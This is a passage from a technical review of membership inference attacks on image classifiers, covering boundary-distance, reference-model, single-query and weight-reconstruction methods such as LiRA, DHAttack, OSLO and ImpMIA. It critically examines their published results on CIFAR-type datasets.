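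They found training-set duplicates for 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100. (Their headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also count duplicates within the test set.) Most of the duplicate pairs came from the same camera shot, with differences such as a shift or a change of colour.

A 110-layer ResNet misclassified none of the duplicated test images in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of those in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets. The gap attack would therefore classify nearly all the duplicates as members. Barz and Denzler did not measure boundary distance, but if the duplicates had the same distribution of distances as members, any threshold that found half of the members would also flag half of the duplicates. Those false positives alone would limit TPR/FPR to about 35 on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, far below 171.

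Whether these are false alarms depends on the purpose of the test. A photographer who wants to know whether a company used a particular picture would probably accept a slightly shifted copy as proof. In the formal membership game, only the exact image counts as a member.

### Non-members very close to a member

Boundary distance cannot separate a member from a sufficiently similar non-member, however accurately an attacker measures it. Suppose two images have the same predicted label and are a distance r apart. The boundary can be reached from the first image by going to the second and continuing from there, so the first image's boundary distance is at most r larger than the second's. The same argument works in reverse, so the two boundary distances differ by at most r.

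For example, if a member is 1.08 from the boundary, an altered copy that has the same label and is 0.05 from the member must be between 1.03 and 1.13 from the boundary. The argument does not cover all near-duplicates, because shifting a photograph by one pixel can move it a long way in pixel space. Networks that train on randomly shifted images may still treat the original and the shifted copy alike.

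In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found the same limit in attacks that use confidence, loss or a model's internal values. They studied whether an attacker could recover missing parts of a training record by testing every possible completion for membership, which works only if the attack can distinguish the true record from very similar ones.

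For CIFAR, each image was first reduced to 50 numbers between −1 and 1, and non-members were then made by changing some of a member's numbers. When the changes added up to less than 0.2, the AUC of a confidence attack stayed below 0.6, and it approached 0.5 as the changes became very small. Including nearby non-members when training the attacks did not solve the problem.

### Unfamiliar images

In the membership game, members and non-members come from the same population. Someone searching a large collection for training images may not have that guarantee, and neural networks often assign high confidence to images unlike any they were trained on.

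In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) tested three attacks that use a model's confidence scores. One target was an 18-layer ResNet trained on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images. It classified 100% of those images and 69.4% of test images correctly. The attack that uses only the highest confidence score found 92% of members, but also flagged 45% of ordinary CIFAR-10 non-members as members.

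They then tested the attacks on images from other sources. The attacks classified more than a third of the images in STL-10 as members, although STL-10 only resembles the training data in content and style. The attacks also classified as members pictures of house numbers, images with scrambled pixels, and images that a generator had produced to resemble CIFAR-10. A generator can produce any number of new images, so there is no limit to the number of false positives.

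Hintersdorf and colleagues also prove that, for almost any non-member, multiplying all its pixel values by a large enough constant makes a ReLU network confident enough for a threshold attack to classify it as a member. They did not test boundary distance, though they expect other kinds of attack to have similar problems. The scaling argument also applies to boundary distance if the ReLU network has no bias terms. Multiplying an image by a positive constant c then multiplies every logit by c, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. Points on the decision boundary therefore stay on the boundary when scaled, and the image's distance to it is multiplied by c.

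An attacker can easily reject images with impossible pixel values. Unfamiliar photographs are a more practical problem, and the experiments do not show how far these photographs lie from the decision boundary.

### When members have the smaller distance

Some attacks rank non-members above members, giving an AUC below 0.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the sizes of the regions a classifier assigns to its classes. An altered record can leave its own class's region and land deep inside another, where the model's confidence is high again. This happens most easily when one class occupies most of the input space.

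*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* always treats a larger distance from the decision boundary as a sign of membership. In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) instead let the attacker learn from examples whether a larger or a smaller distance indicates membership.

Their attack targets services that explain their predictions. One kind of explanation, a counterfactual, is an altered version of the input that receives a different label. The size of the alteration roughly measures the input's distance to the boundary, so the attacker needs only one request, whereas HopSkipJump needs thousands of queries.

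The attacker must already know which images in a small calibration set are members, perhaps because some training images have leaked. The attack first chooses the direction that gives the highest accuracy on this set. It then sets the threshold so that its accuracy is as similar as possible for members and non-members. It repeats both steps for several ways of measuring the alteration and keeps the best measure.

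Hamdache and colleagues used two methods to generate counterfactual images. SEDC divides an image into segments and blurs some of them until the label changes. DiVE uses a generative model to search for a similar image with a different label. They attacked a small convolutional network trained on 9,000 CIFAR-10 images and an 18-layer ResNet trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images. Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Separate calibration sets contained 500 of each for SEDC and 100 of each for DiVE.

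| Images | Counterfactual method | Rule for calling an image a member | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SEDC | More than 2 segments blurred | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiVE | Perceptual difference of at most 0.340 | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SEDC | More than 2 segments blurred | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiVE | Structural difference of at most 0.377 | 75.3% |

Members needed larger changes than non-members with SEDC but smaller ones with DiVE, although both methods explained the same two classifiers. Each classifier has only one decision boundary, so at least one of these measures cannot be a reliable proxy for distance to it.

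DiVE is the more doubtful of the two, because Hamdache and colleagues trained its generative model on the classifier's training images. For CIFAR-10, they used 8,100 of the 9,000 members. A generative model usually reproduces its own training images more accurately than other images, so DiVE's counterfactuals for members may be closer to the originals for reasons unrelated to the boundary. A service that built its explanations this way would still leak membership, but the 84.3% is not evidence that members lie closer to the classifier's boundary.

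The study gives no gap-attack baseline for the image classifiers, so it is also unclear how much of SEDC's success comes from distance. On shopping records, the gap attack was right 69.2% of the time, while a counterfactual method that searches outward from a record in all directions was right 95.0% of the time, with members at the larger distances. On census records, where the model had no accuracy gap, three counterfactual methods were right between 49.1% and 50.6% of the time.

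Learning the direction of the difference requires enough calibration examples. In one test on shopping records, a calibration set of two records gave the wrong direction, and the result became stable at about 30. Smaller differences would require many more. With 30 members and 30 non-members, the difference between their average distances has a standard error of 0.26 standard deviations. A true gap of 0.07 standard deviations, as on Rezaei and Liu's CIFAR-10 ResNet, would appear reversed about 40% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require more than 1,000 members and as many non-members.

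## Comparing each image with models that were not trained on it

A large boundary distance can mean that the model trained on an image, or that the image is easy to classify. An attacker can tell these explanations apart by measuring the same image's distance in models that did not train on it. Those distances estimate how far the image would be from the target model's boundary if that model had not trained on it, and the attacker checks whether the actual distance is larger.

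Suppose an easy non-member lies 3.0 from the target model's boundary, and a hard member lies 0.8 from it. The attacker trains several reference models without either image and measures each image's distance to their boundaries.

| Image | Distance in the target | Average distance in reference models | Difference | Verdict with one threshold at 1.5 | Verdict by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
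| Easy non-member | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 | Member (wrong) | Non-member (right) |
| Hard member | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 | Non-member (wrong) | Member (right) |

No single threshold gets both images right. A threshold between 0.8 and 3.0 gets both wrong, a lower one flags both, and a higher one flags neither.

The attacker also needs to know how much the distance varies between reference models. If the hard image's distance has a standard deviation of 0.2 across them, a distance of 0.8 is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, about 0.6% of models not trained on the image would give a distance that large. If the standard deviation were 0.5, about 16% would, and the same distance would be weak evidence of membership.

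### LiRA

The idea comes from attacks that use confidence or loss. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) compares the target model's loss on a record with the loss of reference models. Carlini and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA).

For each image, the attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the image and half without. From each model, the attacker records

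φ = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the confidence in the true class. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the image and another to the values from models that did not. The score is the probability density of the target's φ under the first distribution, divided by its density under the second.

This φ is close to the logit margin. It equals the true class's logit minus a smoothed maximum of the other logits. If the true class's logit is 4 and the others are 2 and 1, φ is 1.69 and the margin is 2. Carlini and colleagues recommend using the margin itself when the logits are available.

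The same calculation works for distances. Suppose the hard image is at an average distance of 0.9 from the decision boundary in models trained on it, the easy image is at an average distance of 3.2 in models trained on it, and every standard deviation is 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then about 20 for the hard image and 0.7 for the easy one.

Training new models for every image tested takes a lot of compute. An offline version of LiRA uses only models that were not trained on the image, and measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be if it had not been trained on the image either.

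Carlini and colleagues measured what each component of their attack contributes on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. One confidence threshold for all images found no members. Rescaling the confidences and querying shifted and flipped copies found only 0.1% of members, no better than guessing. A separate threshold for each image, set from models not trained on it, found 1.3%. Adding the other components raised this to 7.1%, and the full attack, which also uses models trained on the image, found 8.4%.

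This improvement barely shows in average accuracy. The attack with one threshold was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the simplest attack with per-image thresholds and 63.8% for LiRA. Calibration mainly changes which images an attack is most confident about.

LiRA also worked on CIFAR-10 networks that other people had trained on all 50,000 training images. It identified about 5% of a ResNet-34's training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Rezaei and Liu's distance attack was close to chance on other people's CIFAR-10 networks, but LiRA's success means that a null result from an attack with a single threshold does not show that a model is safe. Boundary distance might not have worked as well as LiRA, which used confidences and had reference models that were trained on many of the images under test.

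LiRA is still the usual baseline, although it loses power when the attacker's assumptions about the target are wrong. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), it is widely regarded as the state of the art at extremely low false-positive rates among attacks that do not need the model's weights.

### DHAttack

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, apply the offline comparison to boundary distance. Their attack, DHAttack, needs only predicted labels and works as follows:

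1. Collect images from the same population as the target's training set, 20,000 by default, and label them by querying the target.
2. Train 256 reference models on these images, leaving out the images whose membership is in question.
3. Move the image in question towards a completely white image in K equal steps, usually between 10 and 50. Record the first step at which the target no longer gives the true label.
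4. Do the same on every reference model, and fit a normal distribution to the results.

If the target's label changes at step d, and the reference models' results have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

relative score = F((d − μ)/σ),

where F is again the normal probability function. A score near 1 means that the image withstands more fading in the target than in almost any model that did not train on it. A misclassified image has d = 0, so the attack also uses the information behind the gap attack.

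This measurement is much coarser than a search for the closest boundary point. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR image is about 28 from white, so each of 30 steps covers about 0.9. Chen and colleagues found a median shortest distance to the boundary of 0.13 for CIFAR-10. The path to white is longer for dark images than for bright ones, but this does not matter because the attack only compares distances for the same image across models.

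The destination image, toward which each test image is faded, should be unlike the test images, because a test image that resembles it might never change label during the fade. On a MobileNetV2 network trained on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that traffic signs generally made better destinations than other CIFAR-10 images, and that a white image was better than most of the traffic signs. A black image worked about as well as a white one. Shrinking the test image instead of fading it gave results close to chance.

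They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 (which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but mostly ImageNet photographs), as well as on shopping records and newsgroup posts. Each image model had 10,000 training images. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, using the number of queries that worked best for that attack.

| Attack | Queries per image | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNetV2 |
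|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes under noise | 100–1,000 | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| HopSkipJump, threshold from a reference model | 6,500–11,000 | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| HopSkipJump, threshold from random images | 700–21,000 | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| HopSkipJump combined with losses from a copied model | 1,000 | 0.34% | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| DHAttack | 30–50 | 1.56% | 2.58% | 2.93% |

Random guessing would find 0.1% of members, so the older attacks barely beat it. DHAttack's true-positive rates are 16 to 29 times its false-positive rate. Its precision is therefore 94% to 97% when half of the images are members, but 63% to 77% when one in ten is, which is well below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require.

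As with LiRA, the average measures improved much less. DHAttack's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for HopSkipJump with a threshold from a reference model.

The exact figures are uncertain, since the paper gives 2.93%, 4.00% and 2.18% in different places for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with matching reference models. The advantage over the older attacks is much larger than these discrepancies.

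The targets were also heavily overfitted, with gaps of 24 to 33 percentage points between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on 30,000 images, the gap fell to 17 points and DHAttack found 0.96% of members. On two traffic-sign models with gaps of 7 and 8 points, it found 0.16% of members on one and 0.68% on the other, while no older attack found more than 0.14% on either. But only 1,500 non-members were available, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% amounts to one or two false positives.

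The number of queries per image does not include the 20,000 queries used to label the reference images. An attacker testing one image would need more queries than HopSkipJump does, and would need fewer only when testing many images. The labelling is not essential, since the attack on VGG-16 still found 1.38% of members with the images' original labels, compared with 1.56%.

Using many reference models matters more. When Li and colleagues used one reference model and subtracted an image's distance to the boundary in that model from its distance in the target, the attack found only 0.32% of members on VGG-16. An image's distance can differ considerably between two models trained on the same data, so one model gives a poor estimate of the average and no estimate of the spread.

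### Shifted copies instead of reference models

Xu proposed a comparison that needs no reference models. The attacker shifts the image by one pixel up, down, left and right, measures the boundary distance of the original and of each copy, and calculates

relative distance = distance of the image − average distance of its copies.

The copies serve as a proxy for how the model would treat the image if it had not trained on it. An easy non-member should have easy copies, so its relative distance should be small even if its boundary distance is large.

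This assumption is doubtful for many networks. Training often includes randomly shifted copies of each image, so a member's shifted copies are effectively members too. Carlini and colleagues found that querying such copies makes LiRA stronger because the model may have trained on them. Subtracting their distances could remove part of the membership signal along with the effect of difficulty.

The method also depends on an accurate search. The usual HopSkipJump search missed the shortest distance for 93 of 200 CIFAR-10 images, although Xu's abstract gives the figure as more than half. When the search was repeated ten times per image from different starting points, the standard deviation of the distances was more than a tenth of their average for 64 of 200 CIFAR-10 images and 118 of 200 CIFAR-100 images.

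The table shows Xu's results for correctly classified images. The improved search is the one that starts from every other class.

| Score | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: TPR at 1% FPR | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, usual search | 0.629 | 0.8% | 0.672 | 1.0% |
| Distance, improved search | 0.638 | 1.2% | 0.681 | 1.4% |
| Relative distance, usual search | 0.665 | 1.8% | 0.729 | 0.2% |
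| Relative distance, improved search | 0.715 | 4.0% | 0.723 | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the improved search raised the AUC by 0.009 for plain distance and by 0.050 for relative distance. Relative distance probably gained more because subtraction removes much of what an image and its copies have in common but not the separate errors of their searches, so those errors make up a larger part of what remains.

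At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the full method found 1.4% of CIFAR-10 members and 0.6% of CIFAR-100 members. Each test had about 500 members, so it found only about seven in CIFAR-10 and three in CIFAR-100.

### Attacks with a single query

An attacker who has reference models can test membership with one query to the target, without measuring its boundary distance. In the example above, the hard image is 0.3 from the boundary in models that were not trained on it and about 0.9 in models that were. The attacker can therefore query the target at a point 0.6 from the image, in the direction of the boundary. Only models trained on the image should give that point the image's true label.

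Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Query Once*, call the region between the two boundaries the improvement area. Their attack, YOQO, trains 16 reference models with the image and 16 without. It then adjusts a copy of the image by gradient descent to minimise

α × (loss for the rival class on models without the image) + (loss for the true class on models with it).

The rival class is the incorrect class to which a model not trained on the image assigns the highest confidence, and α sets the balance between the two aims. If the target model assigns the true label to the adjusted copy, the attack classifies the original as a member. A version that needs less computation uses only models not trained on the image and keeps the copy close to the original.

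On a small network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, YOQO was right 81.7% of the time, and a version that needs less computation was right 79.2% of the time. The boundary attack was right 81.4% of the time but used more than 20,000 queries per image, and the gap attack was right 67.9% of the time. Against an 18-layer ResNet, the boundary attack was right 83.9% of the time and YOQO 78.5%.

Wu and colleagues also tested images that a single threshold handles badly. They took the 10% of images farthest from the boundary, with 100 members and 100 non-members among them. The boundary attack was right on 54.1% of these images and YOQO on 61.2%. Comparison therefore helps with easy images, but YOQO is still only 11.2 percentage points better than guessing.

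YOQO outputs only a yes or no, so the attacker has no score on which to set a stricter threshold. Li and colleagues report that it found 0.17% to 0.18% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack with a single false-positive rate cannot normally be run at a different, chosen rate, so these figures probably come from interpolation and are a poor test of the method. Wu and colleagues did find, however, that a larger α made positive findings more reliable but also made the attack miss more members.

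In OSLO, an attack by Peng and colleagues, the attacker also trains reference models without the image, but divides them into two groups. The attacker uses gradients from the first group to alter the image in small steps, stopping when the second group's confidence in the true class falls below a limit τ. The attacker then sends the altered image to the target. If the target still gives the true label, its decision boundary is unusually far from the original image, and the attacker classifies that image as a member.

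Lowering τ makes the test stricter. On an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 61.0% of members and 30.8% of non-members when it stopped as soon as the label changed on the second group. These shares fell to 13.1% and 3.0% with τ at 0.1, and to 7.8% and 0.9% with τ at 0.01.

The gains over the older label-only attacks were largest at strict thresholds. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

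| False-positive rate | Best older label-only attack | OSLO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 18.9% |

The older attacks include the two original boundary attacks, which used about 6,000 queries per image with HopSkipJump and 700 with Gaussian noise. The second row is more reliable because the first allows only one false alarm among the test's 1,000 non-members.

Peng and colleagues also removed the second group and altered every image by the same maximum amount. With a limit of 16/255 per pixel value, the attack flagged 2.3% of members and 1.4% of non-members, a ratio of 1.6. The full attack with τ at 0.01 had a ratio of 8.7, so most of OSLO's advantage comes from adapting the alteration to each image.

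### How closely the reference models must match

All the attacks that use reference models assume that a non-member is about as far from those models' decision boundaries as it is from the target's. If every image is farther from the target's boundary for a reason other than membership, non-members look like members. In the opening example, if the target's distances were all larger by 1.0, the easy non-member would be at 4.0, compared with a reference average of 3.1, and the attack would classify it as a member.

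Peng and colleagues produced this failure by attacking an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training tends to increase boundary distances. With ordinarily trained reference models, OSLO flagged 95.6% of members and 52.7% of non-members. When the reference models were also adversarially trained, it flagged 15.7% of members and 0.7% of non-members. An attacker with some known non-members could detect the mismatch, because the attack would flag about half of them.

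Smaller mismatches weakened the attack less. OSLO's reference models never had the same architecture as the target, and using a different optimiser also had little effect. When the reference models were trained with Adam and the CIFAR-10 target with ordinary gradient descent, the attack still found 9% to 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Li and colleagues tried every combination of their three architectures for target and reference models on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, DHAttack found between 1.23% and 2.26% of members when the architectures differed, and between 1.56% and 4.00% when they matched. When the target was VGG-16, reference models of either other architecture gave better results than VGG-16 reference models, which suggests that random variation is about as large as the effect of the mismatch.

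In the tests, DHAttack weakened more when the attacker's data came from a different source than the target's training data. Against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, it found 1.56% of members when the attacker had matching data, but 0.86% when the attacker had only ImageNet photographs of the same classes. This is still more than any of the older attacks found with matching data.

The attacker also needs enough images to train the reference models. On CIFAR-10, DHAttack found only 0.25% of MobileNetV2's members with 1,000 reference images, compared with 4.00% with 20,000. Sets larger than 20,000 reduced its success, and Li and colleagues suggest this was because the reference models then generalised better than the target. They recommend using about twice as many images as the target trained on, but on CIFAR-100 the results kept improving up to 40,000 images, four times the target's training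 set.

### Which images the comparison exposes

Models classify an easy image confidently whether or not they trained on it, so comparing them shows little difference. For this reason, Hughes, Jha and colleagues hypothesise in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) that the calibrated signal is concentrated near the decision boundary. They tested this on classifiers that flag harmful or distressed conversations. A separate model selected the conversations whose true labels it was least confident in, and the attack was most successful on these. Their evidence comes only from text, and their attacker could see the classifier's probabilities.

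An experiment by Carlini and colleagues supports the same conclusion for images. They added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's training set and measured how much each image's loss differed between models trained on it and models not trained on it. CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels were the easiest to detect, while correctly labelled ImageNet photographs of the same classes were only slightly easier to detect than ordinary training images.

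But an example can be far from the boundary even when models have low confidence in its label. A photograph of a dog with the wrong label can lie deep inside the region for dogs, far from the region for the labelled class. Training on it has a large effect because the boundary must move past it. The two experiments therefore support looking for members among all the examples that other models get wrong or are unsure about, not only those close to the boundary.

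## Reading membership from the coefficients that rebuild the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can look for members without measuring distances or training reference models. After idealised training, the weights are a sum of the training images' margin gradients, each multiplied by its coefficient λ. Images outside the training set do not appear in that sum. Golbari and colleagues based the ImpMIA attack on this, releasing it in October 2025 and revising it in February 2026. ImpMIA takes a pool of candidate images, finds the coefficients that best rebuild the weights, and treats images with large coefficients as likely members.

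### Rebuilding training images from weights

The idea comes from attempts to recover the training images themselves. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained small fully connected networks on 500 images from two classes, such as animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. They then started with 1,000 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels and the coefficients until the weighted sum of margin gradients came close to the network's weights. Some of the noise images turned into slightly grainy copies of training images.

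Each weight supplies one equation, and the CIFAR-10 network had about 4.1 million weights. The 1,000 invented images have about 3.1 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns. Good copies appeared only for training images on the margin. The theory predicts this, because other images have a coefficient of zero and add nothing to the sum. Larger training sets made recovery harder.

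Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the method to more than two classes. Recovery failed when they gave each image a separate coefficient for every incorrect class, but worked when they kept only the incorrect class with the highest logit, a simplification that ImpMIA also uses. From networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, they recovered 101 recognisable images with ten classes and 40 with two. They suggest that extra classes put more images on the margin. They also recovered images from a network trained on 5,000 images.

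A real attacker would have trouble telling which reconstructed images were good. Haim and colleagues ran their search 100 times per network, which produced 100,000 candidates for a training set of 500. They found the good ones by comparing all the candidates with the true training images, which an attacker would not have.

### Why the weights do not determine the images

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that many false training sets can satisfy the same equations. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, an image's margin gradient changes linearly with its pixels as long as the same units stay active. Take a training image x, any direction ν, and two positive numbers α and β small enough that x + αν and x − βν activate the same units as x and have the same predicted label. Then

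β/(α + β) × (x + αν) + α/(α + β) × (x − βν) = x.

Splitting x's coefficient between the two invented images in these proportions therefore leaves the sum of gradients unchanged. Two training images with the same label and the same active units can also merge into one image somewhere between them.

The invented images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training images do not span the whole pixel space, for example because some pixels are black in every image. Each hidden unit's weights are a sum of training images, so moving an image in a direction perpendicular to all the training images does not change any unit's input. Images invented this way are still on the margin, so knowing the margin's value does not help the attacker reject them.

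Refael and colleagues then tested whether a search finds the true images anyway. They trained a network on 500 random points at a distance of 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, and started searches at various other distances. All the searches fitted the weights about equally well, but the further the starting distance was from 1, the further the results lay from the training points. They also trained networks on CIFAR images after adding a constant to every pixel. When the constant was 0.5, the recovered images only vaguely resembled a few training images, and when it was 5, the attack failed completely.

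They conclude that the attack needs prior knowledge, such as the range of pixel values, but concede that an attacker might be able to learn that range from the model. Smorodinsky and colleagues make the same point. They also prove that when each input is a single number and the network meets some further conditions, an attacker can construct a finite list in which at least a fixed fraction of the points are training points. For images, *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the theory of these attacks as incomplete.

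Membership inference avoids most of this difficulty because the attacker already has the candidate images. Only the coefficients are unknown, and the equations are linear in them. The splitting argument still applies when x is missing from the pool but the pool contains similar images on either side of it, because those images can receive x's coefficient.

### A three-image example

Suppose a model has only three weights, θ = (1, 1.5, 1), and the pool contains two members and one non-member. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from a trained network.)

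| Image | Margin gradient | λ, full pool | λ, second member missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second member | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | – |
| Non-member | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

With the full pool, the coefficients a, b and c of the three images must satisfy

2a + c = 1, a + b = 1.5 and b + c = 1.

The only solution is a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0, so the attack identifies both members and rejects the non-member.

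If the second member is missing from the pool, no coefficients rebuild the weights exactly. The closest fit in Euclidean distance satisfies

5a + 2c = 3.5 and 2a + 2c = 2,

which gives a = c = 0.5. The non-member now looks exactly like the remaining member. The missing image used to supply the third weight, and of the two images left, only the non-member has a gradient that can supply it.

The attacker could notice that something is wrong, because the rebuilt weights, (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), point in a different direction from θ. Their cosine similarity with θ, which would be 1 if the directions matched, is only 0.80.

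The coefficients for all the images have to be fitted jointly. In a homogeneous network, the inner product of the weights with an image's margin gradient is a fixed multiple of that image's logit margin, so comparing each gradient with the weights separately would give no information beyond the margin.

### How ImpMIA fits the coefficients

The attack works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate that the model misclassifies.
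2. Add a mirror image of each remaining candidate, since most models train on flipped copies too.
3. Compute the gradient of each image's logit margin with respect to the weights.
4. Divide the weights into blocks of about 150,000, keeping weights from the same layer or filter together.
5. In each block, find the coefficients that maximise the cosine similarity between the weighted sum of gradients and the actual weights. Penalise negative coefficients, and also penalise large coefficients on images with large margins.
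6. Combine each image's coefficients across blocks. The score rewards a high average, after dropping the extremes, and consistency from block to block.
7. Adjust the scores slightly according to the images' margins.

The blocks are used partly to save memory. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the gradients of 80,000 images and their mirror images would need about 7 terabytes at four bytes per number. One block needs about 96 gigabytes. Golbari and colleagues also found the smaller problems numerically easier. In addition, a non-member that gets a large coefficient in one block by chance is unlikely to get one in most of the others.

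Using blocks of weights can make the coefficients ambiguous, a problem the three-image example does not show. The coefficients are unique only if the gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as images. The full network easily has enough weights, but a block of 150,000 may not, since 80,000 candidates and their mirror images have up to 160,000 coefficients. Many sets of coefficients may then fit one block equally well, and the attack relies on the penalties and the averaging to favour members.

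### Tests against LiRA

Golbari and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, with 25,000 training images per network. They compared ImpMIA with other attacks, including LiRA with 256 reference models.

In the first setting, the attacker knows how the target was trained. The pool contains the 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members from the same source, and the reference models use the target's training settings.

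In the second setting, the attacker lacks this knowledge, so the reference models use the wrong batch size, learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. The pool grows to 80,000 images, of which 25,000 are members, 5,000 are non-members from the same source, and 50,000 come from another dataset. The attacker doesn't know these proportions and trains each reference model on 40,000 images from the pool.

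The table shows the share of members found at false-positive rates of 0.01% and zero.

| Images | Attack | Setup known, 0.01% FPR | Setup known, zero FPR | Setup unknown, 0.01% FPR | Setup unknown, zero FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiRA | 5.28% | 3.56% | 0.55% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImpMIA | 1.48% | 0.90% | 2.76% | 1.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiRA | 24.26% | 15.25% | 7.90% | 2.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImpMIA | 9.66% | 6.73% | 14.86% | 5.26% |
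| CINIC-10 | LiRA | 7.59% | 5.03% | 2.27% | 0.66% |
| CINIC-10 | ImpMIA | 3.67% | 2.28% | 5.32% | 2.47% |

At a 0.01% false-positive rate, LiRA finds two to four times as many members as ImpMIA when the attacker knows the setup, but ImpMIA finds two to five times as many as LiRA when the attacker doesn't. The AUCs hardly differ in the second setting (0.81 for ImpMIA and 0.80 for LiRA on CIFAR-10).

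Having the weights is not enough by itself to find many members at a low false-positive rate. Without knowledge of the setup, an attack that uses only the size of each image's loss gradient also had an AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10, but it found just 0.11% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

### Which missing knowledge hurts LiRA

On CINIC-10, Golbari and colleagues also removed each kind of knowledge separately. These are the shares of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

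| What the attacker lacks | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| Training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| A pool from a single source | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The proportion of members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA does better than ImpMIA in every row except the last, and the results on the other datasets are similar. When only the training settings were unknown, LiRA found 2.56% of CIFAR-10 members and ImpMIA found 1.48%. When the only change was a mixed pool, the two attacks were about equal on CIFAR-10, at 1.94% and 2.14%. The results therefore favor ImpMIA mainly when the attacker lacks all three kinds of knowledge.

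Such an attacker could probably do better with LiRA than these tests suggest. The reference models always used the same wrong settings, with a learning rate ten times too low and a quarter of the epochs. An attacker who has the target model could try several settings and keep those that produce models most like the target.

The second setting also makes ImpMIA's task easier in one respect. ImpMIA's result on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.48% to 2.76% when the attacker lost all this knowledge. ImpMIA never uses the training settings, so only the pool had changed for it. Most of the new non-members came from another dataset, and such images are often easier to reject. A false-positive rate of 0.01% also allows five false alarms among 55,000 non-members, but only two among 25,000.

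### One result in counts

On CIFAR-10 without knowledge of the setup, the results at a false-positive rate of 0.01% correspond to these numbers of images:

| Attack | Members found | Members missed | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpMIA | 690 | 24,310 | About 5 |
| LiRA | 138 | 24,862 | About 5 |

About 99% of the images that ImpMIA flags are members, compared with 96% for LiRA. If only one image in ten were a member, these figures would fall to 97% and 86%. ImpMIA would meet the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require in that case, but it would still miss more than 97% of the training set.

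This estimate depends on where the false alarms come from. If all five came from the 5,000 non-members that share a source with the members, the false-positive rate for non-members from that source would be 0.1%. In a pool drawn only from that source, where one image in ten is a member, about 75% of the flagged images would be members. The published rates do not separate the two groups of non-members.

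An attacker would also have trouble setting the threshold. The researchers knew which images were members, so they could choose the threshold that gave exactly the intended false-positive rate. LiRA's reference models can help an attacker do this, but ImpMIA has none. An ImpMIA user could add known non-members to the pool, such as photographs taken after the model's release. These would have to resemble the other candidates, and at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it takes about 10,000 of them to produce one false alarm on average.

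### Missing members and larger pools

In the three-image example, removing one member made the attack useless. Missing members weaken the attack less on real networks. Golbari and colleagues removed increasing shares of the training set from the CIFAR-10 pool and measured the attack's success on random samples of 8,000 candidates, with an attacker who had no knowledge of the setup.

| Share of training set in the pool | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
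|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at zero FPR | 0.94% | 0.96% | 1.61% | 1.42% | 2.26% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.01% | 3.49% | 5.34% | 5.49% | 6.80% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

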